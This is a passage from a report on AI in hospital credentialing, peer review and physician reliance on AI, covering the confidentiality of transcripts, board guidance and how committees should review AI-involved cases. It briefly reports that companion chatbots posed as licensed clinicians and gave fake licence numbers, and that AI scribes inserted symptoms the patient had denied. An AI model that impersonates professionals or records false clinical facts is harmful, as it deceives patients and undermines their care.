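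Automation could also shorten the wait before a new doctor can see patients. The AMA says that physicians described credentialing as extremely time-consuming, and that some had decided against new jobs or additional privileges because of it. But the AMA promotes its own credentialing product, VeriCre, as a way to speed up the process, so its claims are not independent evidence. Independent figures on how much time AI saves in credentialing appear to be lacking. A hospital could measure this itself by recording how long each stage takes before and after it introduces the software. Timing each stage matters because a faster document check will not help much if the file then waits a month for the committee to meet.

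### AI in the committee room

Committees can also use AI to record and transcribe meetings, draft minutes, summarize long charts and write letters to the practitioner. Each of these tasks can affect what the committee decides or who later reads its discussions, even though none is formally a decision.

Filippazzo (2026), also of HortySpringer, says that peer review protection generally does not allow a hospital to withhold an entire credentialing file. Depending on state law, the protection may cover the committee's deliberations, recommendations and evaluations, but placing an ordinary document in the file does not protect that document. Katten's *Keeping Information Peer Review Protected in the Digital Age* lists reports that a peer review committee requested and minutes about individual applicants as often protected.

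Whether an AI summary is protected as peer review may therefore depend on who requested it and why. In a question-and-answer document, the AMA says that credentialing counts as peer review if the hospital structures it correctly, but recruiting and human resources work does not. A summary that a credentials committee orders through an approved system has a better claim to protection than one that a recruiter makes with a chatbot, even if the text is identical.

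The commentator Stein says in *Protect Peer Review Privileges or Risk Serious Consequences* that the protection applies only in the peer review setting, which often means the duration of a committee meeting. An AI notetaker that runs from when the first member joins a video call until the last one leaves may record remarks about a colleague that fall outside the protected period.

Mouzaffar (2026), a HortySpringer lawyer, advises against recording discussions of peer review or patient care because a recording preserves everything members said, while minutes should contain only a brief description. ICD10monitor's *Practical Pitfalls to Avoid with AI* warns that readers of a transcript cannot tell whether a sarcastic comment was serious, and that prosecutors can make gallows humour look damning to a jury. A transcript that contradicts the approved minutes could also weaken them as the best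 evidence of what happened, according to Proskauer's *Seven Questions for Legal and Compliance Before Adopting AI Transcription Services*.

A practitioner who believes the committee was biased might want this kind of record. The confidentiality that encourages frankness can also hide unfair treatment. Brief minutes should therefore at least record the evidence the committee considered and its reasons, so that the practitioner can respond to them.

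An outside vendor creates a further risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* (2026) warns that confidentiality and legal privilege may be in doubt if the vendor keeps access to recordings or uses them for training, although the law is unsettled. That commentary is about companies in general. For hospitals, the risk may vary by state because peer review statutes differ in what they protect and in how a hospital can lose the protection.

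Katten's *Year in Review Legal Impact on MSPs* (2023) describes a court ruling that federal law makes information the Data Bank sends to a hospital privileged, regardless of state law. Staff who paste a Data Bank report into a public chatbot disclose that protected information to an outside company. Hospitals therefore have a second reason, besides the danger of misinterpretation, to follow the stricter part of the NAMSS toolkit.

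State protection may also fail in federal court. Presnell on Privileges' *Peer Review Privilege in Federal Courts* (2025) explains that federal privilege law governs cases that raise federal questions. In its example, a man died in a Tennessee emergency room after his transfer from a county jail, and his estate brought only federal claims and then requested the hospital's peer review materials. According to Stein, peer review records also typically lack protection in federal discrimination and civil rights suits. If the committee used a recorder, a practitioner who alleges racial discrimination might therefore obtain a full transcript instead of two paragraphs of minutes.

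Private use of chatbots can create unprotected records as well. The ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* reports that in February 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that documents an executive had created with AI and sent to his lawyer were not privileged. ProAssurance's *AI and Privilege* describes the ruling as an application of the settled rule that attorney-client privilege does not cover research a lawyer has not directed. Peer review protection is separate from that privilege, but if a committee chair asks a public chatbot how to deal with a difficult surgeon, the conversation may have neither protection.

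Case summaries raise a different concern, because an omission can change the finding. Suppose a patient deteriorated overnight, and the summary says that the surgeon did not come in until 6 a.m. but omits the chart's record that a nurse called the wrong number twice. The surgeon would look negligent. The member who presents the case should therefore read the original record, and the surgeon should be able to point out what the summary left out.

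Draft letters need the same attention. A letter that adds an allegation the committee never made, or omits one it did make, could deprive the practitioner of proper notice. A draft that calls a routine review an "investigation" could start a dispute about whether the hospital must report a later resignation to the Data Bank.

### The 2024 advice on committee recordings

In 2024 a law firm published recommendations for hospitals that allow AI in confidential peer review meetings, in an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The article warns that AI-generated minutes or summaries may not count as privileged and questions whether hospitals should allow AI in these meetings at all. For those that do, it recommends five measures:

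1. Announce at the start that AI will record and summarise the meeting, and that nobody may make another recording.
2. Label documents that AI helped to produce, and review them before adopting them as official records.
3. Prohibit AI from making decisions, which must remain in the medical staff's sole discretion and rest on independently verified information.
4. Erase all recordings routinely within 30 days of the meeting.
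5. Have a person check any letter or memo that AI drafts, and label the draft.

The announcement is useful because it discourages members from running their own notetakers, but it may not satisfy the law everywhere. Duane Morris' *AI Transcription Tools* lists California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania among the states that require participants' consent to a recording. A committee in one of these states would be safer asking each person to agree, including a practitioner who attends to explain a case.

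Labels make people less likely to mistake an unchecked draft for the committee's own work. They do not make a document confidential, and a reviewer can still approve a labelled draft carelessly.

The third measure is stronger than either NAMSS formulation because it requires independently verified information. A committee that refused an applicant because of a risk score would violate it, even if every member had voted. The reference to the medical staff's sole discretion is less accurate, because the governing body makes the final decision on appointments.

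### Can a hospital erase the recordings?

Routine deletion of records limits how much a later lawsuit, security breach or careless employee can expose. But organisations must preserve relevant records once they reasonably anticipate litigation. Skadden (2026) advises company boards that routinely deleting AI transcripts may be defensible in normal circumstances, but that deleting them once this duty applies can lead to accusations of spoliation, the improper destruction of evidence. Hospitals face the same problem.

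The exception could apply very often in peer review. Committees often meet because a patient died, a family complained or a colleague raised a concern, so the hospital may already expect a lawsuit when the meeting begins. A practitioner who is disciplined might also sue. Confidentiality does not remove the duty, because a hospital can be required to keep a document it is entitled to withhold so that a court can decide whether the protection applies.

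The 30-day period can also end before the deadline to request a hearing. Suppose the medical executive committee votes on 1 March to recommend ending a surgeon's privileges and notifies her on 8 March. Under the procedure in the 1986 Act, she has until at least 7 April to request a hearing, but the hospital would have erased the recording by 31 March. If she later claimed that the members had decided against her before seeing the evidence, the hospital would have to explain why it destroyed the recording while she could still challenge the decision.

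An established schedule would help the hospital show that it had not acted in bad faith. In federal civil cases, courts may impose the harshest penalties for lost electronic records only if a party intended to deprive the other side of them. These penalties include telling the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. Courts can order lesser measures if the loss harmed the other side's case. State courts have their own rules.

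Deleting a recording may also be illegal or incomplete. Mouzaffar says that some state laws require hospitals to keep all documentation of their meetings, and that copies may remain on outside servers after staff delete the local file. The hospital could then lose the ability to use the recording in its own defense, while the other side's lawyer could still obtain a copy from the vendor.

The Mondaq recommendation therefore needs an exception that stops deletion as soon as the hospital anticipates a dispute. Skadden recommends that retention policies explain when preservation overrides routine deletion. For peer review, the policy could name events that automatically stop deletion, such as a patient's death, a lawyer's letter or a proposal to restrict privileges. It would also have to cover drafts, summaries and the vendor's copies. Proskauer notes that organisations that are often in litigation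 may be unable to delete AI records, even inaccurate ones.

With that exception, a hospital would keep the recordings most likely to matter in court and erase mainly the uneventful ones. This removes much of the benefit of erasure, so several lawyers prefer not to create the recordings. In Mondaq's *Does Your AI Notetaker Waive Your Attorney-Client Privilege*, Jeff Gifford recommends banning AI notetakers from board and committee meetings. Mouzaffar would permit recording for general business, such as a discussion of the handwashing policy, but would pause it as soon as patient care comes up. A person would then take brief notes and write the minutes of the case discussion. This takes some staff time, and any detail missing from the notes is lost.

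## When is relying on AI a failure of professional judgement?

Reviewers cannot judge whether a doctor was careful in following an AI recommendation solely by whether the recommendation was correct. They need a standard that considers both how the doctor used the system and what happened to the patient. The closest thing to a national standard in the United States comes from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the association of the state agencies that license and discipline physicians.

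FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) is guidance and doesn't bind boards or physicians, but it is a good indication of how boards are likely to think. The committee that wrote it included members of nine state boards, as two lawyers point out in a commentary on JD Supra.

### What the Federation expects of physicians

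State boards have power over physicians, not software, so FSMB treats AI like any other tool. The physician who uses it is ultimately responsible and should be accountable for any harm. Once she has consulted an AI system, she cannot ignore its output. She needs a reason to follow or depart from its advice, and the patient's record should show how she used the system. Following AI without a reason may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be".

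The FSMB says a physician who follows an AI's advice should be prepared to explain why, but one who departs from it should write down her reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly. It adds that her reason should generally be that following the AI would not have met the standard of care, which is too narrow. Suppose a system recommends surgery for a man's slipped disc, and physiotherapy would be equally acceptable. A doctor who chooses physiotherapy because the man dreads an anaesthetic has a good reason, although surgery would also have met the standard. The extra paperwork also makes following the AI the easier choice for a doctor in doubt, which is a poor incentive if the aim is to prevent over-reliance.

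The statement that physicians should be accountable for any harm is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. Read literally, it would put a physician at fault whenever AI-assisted care hurt a patient, however good her reasons were. But if poor reasoning is a failure even when the patient does well, harm alone should not be enough to fault a physician who reasoned well. The statement is compatible with the rest of the guidance only if "accountable" means that she must explain her decision, not that she is to blame for the result.

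Some AI systems are "black boxes", too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. FSMB does not want to ban them, because they may benefit patients greatly. The physician should be able to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached its output, but need not reconstruct every step. She should also be able to explain why following or ignoring the output met the standard of care.

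She can often meet the second demand by pointing to the system's results on similar patients, but the first may encourage her to invent an explanation. If a system highlights the upper left lung, a radiologist can say that it reacted to something there, but she may not know whether that was a tumour, an old scar or a fault in the image. In the experiments on explanations described earlier, plausible supporting material often made clinicians more willing to accept wrong answers.

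The Washington State Medical Association (WSMA, 2024) objected to a similar draft policy in its state because physicians would have to understand details of algorithms that may be proprietary. FSMB partly addresses this objection by asking the hospitals and insurers that choose AI tools to train physicians to use them and to share reports on how the tools perform.

FSMB also includes a figure that relates a tool's risk to its function. The more the function resembles the practice of medicine, the greater the general risk to patients, and the more closely a board should examine the physician who used the tool. According to the JD Supra commentary, administrative tasks are at the low end and clinical decision support is at the high end, with chatbots and talk therapy just below it. A board would therefore examine a doctor who let AI choose an antibiotic more closely than one who let it book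 appointments.

How closely a tool's function resembles medicine is an imperfect guide to its danger, though it is a sensible way for a board to decide where to look first. Scheduling software that drops an urgent cancer referral can do more harm than a diagnostic program that suggests the wrong cream for mild eczema. A tool's function is also a poor guide to how easily a doctor could have noticed the mistake.

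The approach is hardest to apply to autonomous AI. Sherman (2026), an FSMB speaker presenting his personal views in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, says that boards already know how to review a clinician's judgement about an AI suggestion, but that the existing analysis starts to work less well when the system acts by itself. A rule about following or departing from advice can't be applied if no physician saw the advice.

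### What boards have done since 2024

The 2024 report remains the AI policy in FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium*, but FSMB is preparing a successor. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will draft recommendations or model guidelines, focusing particularly on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. Its work includes identifying the standards of care that apply to AI tools. Sherman gives April 2027 as the date for the group's report.

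Individual boards have mostly taken the same approach as FSMB. Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial/Augmented Intelligence* (2024) holds physicians responsible for their care regardless of who introduced AI into the practice. They must be able to assess the quality of its output and must not let over-reliance compromise their own decisions. New Mexico Medical Board's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024) is more explicit about discipline. Under that policy, failing to understand or oversee AI properly could count as unprofessional conduct, with penalties ranging from a letter of concern to the loss of a licence. The board judges each case separately, so physicians there don't know how much oversight would be enough.

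The Washington Medical Commission, the state's licensing board, went further in a 2026 draft. According to the AMA's *Aug 28 2026 State Advocacy Update* (2026), the draft makes the physician fully responsible for any error or harm from an AI tool, even if the tool failed and her employer required her to use it. The AMA objected that this would treat AI differently from every other medical product and give physicians a reason to avoid it. The AMA represents the physicians who would be held responsible, but its alternative has merit. It would assign responsibility according to control, as the AMA's own framework proposes. The commission had not yet voted on the draft when the AMA published its update.

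There appears to be no published case of a US board disciplining a physician for relying on AI output. This doesn't show that physicians always rely on it well, because a board could punish the same conduct as poor record-keeping or substandard care without mentioning AI, and many boards are only beginning to consider AI. Sherman cites a review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards, which found that 24 had put AI on an agenda since 2023.

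The most prominent board action over AI so far is a complaint that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed in May 2026, which Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls the first of its kind. According to Sherman, the state wants to stop Character.AI's companion bots from posing as licensed clinicians, after test bots gave fake Pennsylvania licence numbers. The complaint concerns who may claim to practise medicine, so it will not settle how a licensed doctor should use AI.

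Medical licensing boards do not always control which AI tools reach patients. In April 2026, Utah's board urged the state to suspend its AI prescription programme. The board argued in a letter, quoted in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), that medical professionals should review such proposals before they take effect. The state refused, Sherman says.

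### How doctors rely on other sources

Doctors constantly rely on work they cannot repeat. When a laboratory reports a patient's potassium level, the doctor cannot measure it herself and may not know how the analyser works. She can trust the result because the laboratory regularly tests the machine on samples of known concentration and its staff are accountable for mistakes. If the level is dangerously high but the patient feels well and has a normal heart tracing, she sends a second sample, since blood cells that burst in the tube release potassium. She has to notice when a result does not fit the patient, even if she cannot explain how the analyser produced it.

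A radiologist's report is different because few doctors know how often a particular radiologist is wrong. They rely instead on the radiologist's training and licence, and on being able to phone and ask what she saw. Whether they should rely on the report also depends on the question they asked, because a scan designed to find kidney stones may be unsuitable for ruling out a blocked artery, even if the radiologist read it perfectly.

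Relying on the report does not release the doctor from other duties. DAS, a Dutch legal insurer, describes a case in which the Netherlands' central disciplinary tribunal warned a urologist. The tribunal found that his patient had not received enough information about the radiologist's findings to participate fully in the treatment decision.

Consultants can examine the patient, give reasons and say when a question is outside their field. A general practitioner asks a cardiologist about a heart drug because the cardiologist knows more about it. It would be odd for the general practitioner to reject the advice merely because she could not have arrived at it herself, but she must still notice if the patient is allergic to the recommended drug.

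A dosing calculator's formula is usually published, and its arithmetic is dependable. The danger is that someone will enter the wrong inputs or use the calculator on a patient the formula doesn't fit. For example, they may type a weight in pounds into a field for kilograms, or use a standard kidney function formula on a man who has lost most of his muscle, which can make his kidneys look healthier than they are.

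An image reader that looks for one condition, and that the hospital tests regularly, has much more in common with a laboratory analyser than a general chatbot does. A chatbot will answer almost any question in the same confident prose, its accuracy on one kind of question may not be a good guide to its accuracy on another, and the vendor may replace the model without the doctor noticing. Chatbots that score highly in examinations can do much worse when they deal with real people. *AI medical chatbots* (Salisbury, 2026) cites a study in which they reached the right diagnosis in only 35 per cent of such cases, though newer models may do better.

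### A test for acceptable reliance

These comparisons suggest four conditions for relying on an AI output:

1. Someone has measured how often the system is wrong at this task, and it performs well enough for the decision.
2. The practitioner is using it for the purpose and the kind of patient for which it was tested.
3. Identifiable people maintain the system and act on reports of errors.
4. The practitioner has looked for signs that the output is wrong for this patient, with an effort that reflects the possible harm and the time available.

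An individual doctor cannot establish the first and third conditions alone. Unless she has a reason to doubt the hospital's approval of a system, she can reasonably rely on it, as she relies on the hospital's choice of laboratory. She is partly responsible for the second condition, because she chooses when to use the system, and almost entirely responsible for the fourth.

An override should meet a comparable standard. Good reasons include a fact the system did not have, a patient unlike those it was tested on, a visible fault in the input, or the patient's own wishes. A general dislike of computers is not a reason, and having once seen the system make a mistake is a weak one if the system is usually right.

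Reviewers can also ask whether the practitioner would have acted the same way if the output had contained an error that a competent colleague could have noticed. If so, she was not exercising judgement, even if the output happened to be correct.

### One chest scan, four versions

Suppose a 60-year-old woman arrives in the emergency department at night with chest pain and slight breathlessness. Her doctor orders a scan to look for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The hospital has tested an AI system for this task and allows emergency doctors to act on its result before the radiologist's full report arrives in the morning. The usual treatment is a blood thinner, which can cause serious bleeding.

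| AI result and response | What the doctor did | What happened | Her judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged a clot; followed | Started a blood thinner without opening the scan or checking the chart for bleeding risks | The patient recovered | Poor |
| Missed a small clot; followed | Confirmed that the scan was clear enough to read, found a likelier cause of the symptoms and explained when to return | The clot grew and the patient came back seriously ill | Sound |
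| Correctly flagged a clot; overridden | Saw that the image was blurred at the flagged spot and that the patient had a recent bleeding ulcer, consulted the on-call radiologist and arranged an urgent repeat scan before treatment | The patient collapsed before the repeat scan | Sound |
| Flagged a clot that was not there; overridden | Dismissed the flag because she ignores all the system's alerts | The patient avoided an unnecessary drug | Poor |

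The doctor was lucky in both versions that ended well. In the first, she would have given the same drug even if the patient had a bleeding ulcer. In the last, she would have sent the patient home even with a real clot. The outcome also didn't depend on the quality of her judgement in any version. The patient in the first would still have recovered if she had checked the chart, and the patient in the second would still have been harmed if she had skipped every check.

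Some bad outcomes are unavoidable even when everyone relies on the system sensibly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 100 patients like this woman have a clot, and that the system flags 18 of them and correctly clears 76 of the 80 who have none. A doctor who relied only on its negative results would send home 78 patients, including two with a clot.

The hospital should decide whether that risk is acceptable before it lets doctors act on the result. If it accepts the risk, even a careful doctor will eventually discharge someone who comes back very ill. Reviewers are likely to see that patient's chart and not the other 38, and once they know she had a clot, her slight breathlessness will look more significant than it did at the time.

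### Hard cases

Suppose a doctor approves an AI-drafted message about a patient's test results without opening it, and the message is correct. The patient isn't harmed, but the doctor would have approved a wrong message just as readily. The Medical Board of California explains that health facilities there must tell patients when they use generative AI to communicate clinical information, unless a licensed or certified person has read and reviewed the message. The doctor's approval can also mislead the patient if it leads a hospital to treat the message as reviewed and leave out the notice.

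Regulators treat clinical notes the same way whether a person or AI wrote the first draft. Doctors Manitoba's *AI Scribe Reminder* tells physicians that they are as responsible for a note drafted by AI as for one drafted by a human assistant, and mentions software that inserted a symptom the patient had denied. *Using AI Scribes in Your Practice* (2024), from Ontario's medical regulator, CPSO, tells physicians to review AI notes carefully. US medical boards based 6 per cent of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 on inadequate record-keeping, according to FSMB. Leaving AI output unread is not always a failure, though. If a hospital openly sends routine reminders automatically and checks a sample of them, no doctor has claimed to read each one.

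A doctor who uploads a patient's record to an unapproved chatbot may break privacy rules or hospital policy even if the answer she gets is excellent. Ruprecht (2026), in *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*, reports that many doctors use chatbots their employers have not authorised, and that these chatbots are receiving patient information. Some are advertised as "HIPAA compliant", referring to the federal health privacy law, but a former head of HIPAA enforcement said that companies should not use the term.

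Whether she made a poor clinical judgement is a separate matter. If she asks the chatbot about a drug interaction without identifying anyone, then reads and acts on the official prescribing information it directs her to, she has relied on a sound source. If she takes the dose straight from the chatbot, she cannot cite any measurement of its accuracy, and nobody at the hospital is responsible for it. The New Mexico Medical Board applies the ordinary standard of care to clinical AI that the FDA has not cleared, so the lack of clearance does not by itself make the care substandard.

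A practitioner is in a harder position when a hospital requires her to use an AI tool but gives her no time to check it, as when a radiologist must use AI and is expected to finish a scan every two minutes. The Oregon Medical Board and the Washington draft would both still hold her responsible. It makes little sense to fault her for omitting a check that her working conditions ruled out, but she still has some choices. She can spend longer on the scans where a missed finding would be most dangerous, tell the hospital in writing that she cannot check the rest, and refuse to sign any result she has a specific reason to distrust. If she does these things and an undetectable error gets through, the fault lies mainly with whoever set the pace.

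The AMA asked the Washington commission to recognise a limit of this kind when a tool is mandatory, or when it malfunctions despite the physician's reasonable review. Boards already know that employers can constrain doctors. Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence* describes a separate FSMB report, approved in May 2026 after a two-year study of outside influence on clinical judgement, including from restrictive employment arrangements.

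Finally, a doctor might never consult a tool that would have helped. FSMB warns that physicians who underestimate AI may miss ways to improve patients' outcomes. The JD Supra commentary reads the guidance more strongly, as suggesting that failing to use a superior tool could contribute to a breach of the standard of care. The Oregon Medical Board recommends that clinicians learn to use relevant AI tools to keep pace with a rising standard. The Washington draft, however, lets physicians decide when and how to use AI.

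If the standard is what a reasonably competent practitioner would do, a doctor is not always free to ignore AI. Ignoring a tool becomes a failure when the tool has a proven benefit for the decision in question, is readily available, and offers something that her other methods do not. An emergency doctor who gets an immediate reading from an experienced radiologist may lose nothing by skipping an AI clot detector. Most physicians now use AI for something, but that does not show that competent doctors would use any particular system for any particular diagnosis, so it is poor evidence of a duty to use one.

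### When the AI is more accurate than the practitioner

Requiring doctors to have independent reasons for following AI advice can remove the benefit of a more accurate system. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 per cent of cases and an AI system in 90 per cent. If she accepts its advice only when her own reasoning leads to the same conclusion, she will always give the answer she would have given without it, and her accuracy will stay at 75 per cent.

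This is a realistic concern for diagnosis. MedBound Times describes an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1, already an old model by then, reached 78 per cent accuracy on complex published cases and outperformed experienced doctors in diagnosing real emergency patients.

FSMB's demand for a rationale need not have this effect, because a doctor's reasons for trusting a source can also be her rationale for following it. A general practitioner follows a cardiologist's advice without being able to work it out herself. Similarly, a doctor could justify following an AI system without producing a second diagnosis of her own. She could say that the system had outperformed unaided doctors on this question, that her patient resembled those in the tests, and that she had looked for signs of error and found none.

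Doctors might paste this explanation into every chart. They could reuse the part about the system's accuracy, but they should write the part about the patient afresh each time. In the invented example, the clot detector was right about 18 of the 22 high-risk patients it flagged, or 82 per cent. Suppose the hospital also uses it on 400 patients with milder symptoms, of whom 20 have a clot. With the same error rates, it would flag 18 of those 20 and 19 of the other 380, so just under half of its flags would be right. A doctor who reads scans less well than the software can still recognise which group her patient belongs to and seek confirmation before starting a risky drug.

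A physician should be more cautious about overriding the system when her only reason is that she disagrees with it. The published figures from the dermatology experiment with CORA, described earlier, imply 219 decisions in which only one of the two, the physician's first answer or CORA's, was right. CORA was right in about 171 of them (78 per cent), so a physician who knew only that the answers differed would usually have done better to accept CORA's. But the physicians in the experiment had only the same written questions as CORA. A doctor on a ward may also know that the patient stopped taking her tablets last week, which could be a good reason to overrule even a very accurate system.

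For some tasks the practitioner has no such extra information. A family doctor who receives an AI grading of a retinal photograph usually cannot read the photograph well enough to find an error in the grading. She can check that the image belongs to the right patient, that the system was tested on similar patients, and that someone follows up the result. If she were asked to justify the grading itself, she would either do so as a formality or make a worse decision. If the grading is wrong, reviewers should first question those who tested the system and chose to use it.

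## How should peer review handle a case in which a practitioner relied on AI?

The 2024 Mondaq article that recommended erasing committee recordings also recommends peer review when a practitioner jeopardises patient care by relying on AI instead of exercising professional medical judgement. The recommendation is one sentence long, and the article gives no procedure for carrying it out.

Hospitals have little other guidance. Good Samaritan Hospital's *Practitioner/Advanced Practice Provider Peer Review Program*, a detailed policy from Ohio, lists many reasons to review a case, but AI is not among them. Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI covers how to govern AI tools but not how to review a practitioner who used one. *AI in clinical documentation*, a 2026 opinion article on KevinMD, claims that few institutions have clear policies on how much documented human engagement an AI recommendation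 needs before it carries authority. Some hospitals may have unpublished rules, but the rest will have to adapt the procedure they use for any other questioned case.

### Which cases should reach reviewers?

The Mondaq trigger is hard to apply because it depends on whether the doctor used her judgement, which reviewers can't know until they have looked into the case. The chart seldom helps, since an order for a blood thinner looks the same whether she worked out the dose or accepted the software's suggestion.

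Peer review misses most over-reliance on AI that causes no harm. The word "jeopardises" is broad enough to cover a near miss, but someone has to notice the near miss first. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. A later trial of such a system, with 9,691 patients, recorded no serious adverse events attributed to it. A hospital that waits for injuries before reviewing cases could miss nearly all reliance of this kind.

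The trigger also leaves out under-reliance on AI. A doctor who dismisses a correct sepsis warning has not relied on AI, but she can harm a patient as badly as a doctor who follows a false warning.

A more useful trigger for review would be that an AI output was available for a decision that harmed the patient or could have done. It would apply whether the practitioner followed the output, overrode it or never opened it, and it would not presume fault. Most such cases can reach peer review by the usual routes, which HortySpringer (2025) advises hospitals to define in their policies. The hospital mainly needs to add a question about AI to the screening form and have quality staff answer it from the software's logs. KevinMD recommends labeling AI-generated content in the chart, which would make the answer easier to find.

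A hospital could detect over-reliance that caused no harm by copying the Kenyan method and comparing a random sample of AI outputs with the final notes. The sample should cover everyone who uses the tool, so that the check remains routine monitoring rather than an inquiry into one person.

### Preserving what the practitioner saw

At Good Samaritan Hospital, as elsewhere, quality staff screen a case before a committee sees it, and the committee may not meet for weeks. By then a vendor may have updated the software or deleted its logs, so the hospital should secure the evidence at screening:

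- the output as it appeared on the screen, with any dates, warnings or confidence rating;
- the data the software used, and any newer data it did not use;
- the product, its version and the hospital's own settings;
- the full prompt and conversation, if the tool was a chatbot;
- access logs showing which parts of the record the practitioner opened, and when;
- what she did with the output, such as accepting, editing or rejecting it.

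Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a similar set of fields for AI incident reports, though nobody has yet tested their scheme in practice. The software version is easy to overlook, but reviewers who run the case through the current version may see an answer that the practitioner never received. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of FDA-approved radiology AI devices in which 44.9 per cent had received software version updates.

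To review a case involving AI, a hospital needs enough evidence to establish how the output entered the decision, but it does not have to explain every calculation inside the model. Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026) point out in *After harm involving AI* that incident analysis reconstructs decisions from the available evidence and has never required complete access to a clinician's thoughts. They expect that AI cases may require new duties to log, keep and share data. A hospital would be wise to put these duties into its contract with the vendor, because the vendor may hold the only copy of the data.

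Logs can also mislead. If the laboratory page was open for four seconds, the log doesn't show whether the doctor read it. If she never opened the page, a nurse may have told her the result.

Preserving evidence can conflict with protecting the next patient. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a European case study of software that reads prostate scans, advises radiology teams to keep the scans, outputs and heatmaps and to avoid local fixes during the investigation. This is sound advice for preserving evidence, but a hospital cannot leave a dangerous dosing tool running in the meantime. It can save a copy of the settings, switch the tool off and postpone the repair until the investigation ends.

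### The practitioner's account and the choice of reviewer

Good Samaritan Hospital's committee can send the practitioner a "letter seeking information". Unless the circumstances are exceptional, it must give her a chance to respond before finding that her care was anything other than appropriate. She may also ask to meet the committee. HortySpringer (2026) says physicians generally have no right to bring a lawyer to a routine meeting of this kind unless the bylaws, hospital policy or state law grants it. If the physician's lawyer is not allowed to attend, it says, the hospital's lawyer should stay away too.

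The committee should start by asking the practitioner open questions, before showing her the access log. It should ask what dose she had in mind before the software suggested one, what data she believed the software had used, and what would have made her reject its suggestion. If she sees the log first, she may unconsciously fit her memory to it. She must still see the log and have a chance to correct it before the committee reaches a finding.

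The committee also needs to know about the practitioner's working conditions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite recent work arguing that clinicians can oversee AI meaningfully only if they have enough knowledge to judge its output, the mental space to do so, the authority to decide, and a real opportunity to intervene. A doctor covering 25 patients who needed a supervisor's permission to change a dose lacked at least one of these.

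A reviewer from the same specialty can judge a dose but may not know where the software gets its data. Good Samaritan Hospital allows an outside review when a case involves a new technology that its own staff do not understand. Its requirements for the outside physician include board certification and at least five years' practice in the specialty, but none specifically concerns software. It would be better to pair a clinical reviewer with a pharmacist or informatics specialist who explains the tool but does not vote. The vendor should supply facts but no opinions about fault, because it benefits if the committee blames the practitioner. A colleague who persuaded the hospital to buy the tool has a similar but milder conflict of interest.

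Cases in which a practitioner overrode the AI need extra care because the reviewers may share the practitioner's distrust of software. Weiss and Richman argue that digital tools whose diagnoses compare favourably with experts' are weakening the justification for peer review. Even a committee that rejects this argument should check the tool's measured accuracy before deciding that an override was reasonable.

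### Guarding against hindsight

Knowing the outcome can distort a review, as in the chest scan example. Johnston and colleagues recommend that reviewers first reconstruct how the clinician, the software and the surroundings interacted at the time, and only then assign responsibility.

A peer review committee can show colleagues the chart up to the moment of the decision, along with the screen as it appeared then, and ask what they would do without telling them the outcome. This works better if the case is mixed with similar ones that ended well, because otherwise the colleagues will guess that something went wrong.

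This resembles the "substitution test" in Good Samaritan Hospital's policy, under which care is appropriate if most peers would have responded similarly in similar circumstances. AI makes that test harder to interpret. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, physicians ended with the right answer in only about a third of the cases the system got wrong. If hospital staff perform similarly, most doctors who miss an AI error would pass the test.

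If most competent doctors would have accepted the AI's recommendation, clearing the practitioner is fair when the error was hard to see. But when most competent doctors would accept a dangerous recommendation, the hospital has an unsafe process, and the committee should report that even as it closes the case against the individual. Comparing the practitioner with most competent doctors is also too lenient a test when the missed check was easy and everyone knows it is necessary. Colleagues should therefore tell the committee which checks they consider essential, as well as what they would have done on a busy afternoon.

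### Separate findings on the practitioner and the system

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* reports that root cause analyses of medical incidents commonly stop at human error without identifying the factors behind it. AI may make this worse, because the clinician is the easiest person to identify. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that the human operator nearest to a failure may bear most of the responsibility for it, despite having had little control.

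The research literature has the same tendency. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 papers, found 13 that held that the clinician remains responsible. Only two highlighted the growing influence of vendors, developers and the people who design clinical workflows.

A committee can make two findings in every AI case, one about the practitioner's care and one about the system she worked in. For the second, it can check the possible sources of a wrong AI-supported decision listed in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*: the model, the input data, the local workflow, the user interface and the degree of human oversight. One finding should not cancel the other. If the tool was faulty and the doctor ignored a clear warning, neither she nor the hospital that installed the tool is excused.

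Hospitals already separate these questions to some extent by sending system problems to a different committee. A Stanford Health Care policy also provides for sharing findings with those who can improve the system, without identifying the practitioner. The timing can still be unfair to the practitioner. If the peer review committee decides in March and the AI governance group discovers in June that the software was using old data, the committee will have judged the practitioner without knowing the most important fact.

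The two groups should therefore work from one agreed chronology, completed before either reaches a conclusion, but share little else. *From Blame to Learning* describes the London Protocol, a method for analysing clinical incidents that keeps the analysis separate from disciplinary procedures. Staff have good reason to say less in a safety interview if they fear it will end up in a disciplinary file.

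### Error, risky habit and recklessness

Many hospitals judge individual conduct by the principles of "just culture", which bases the response more on the kind of choice a person made than on how bad the outcome was. *Health Law* (2020), an article in the AMA's ethics journal, describes a scale that runs from ordinary human error through risky behaviour and recklessness to purposeful harm. In this model, negligence includes unintentional errors and risky behaviour, but not recklessness. Criminal law draws these lines less clearly, with overlapping terms such as "wanton", "gross" and "wilful" negligence.

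Applied to AI, the first three grades look like this:

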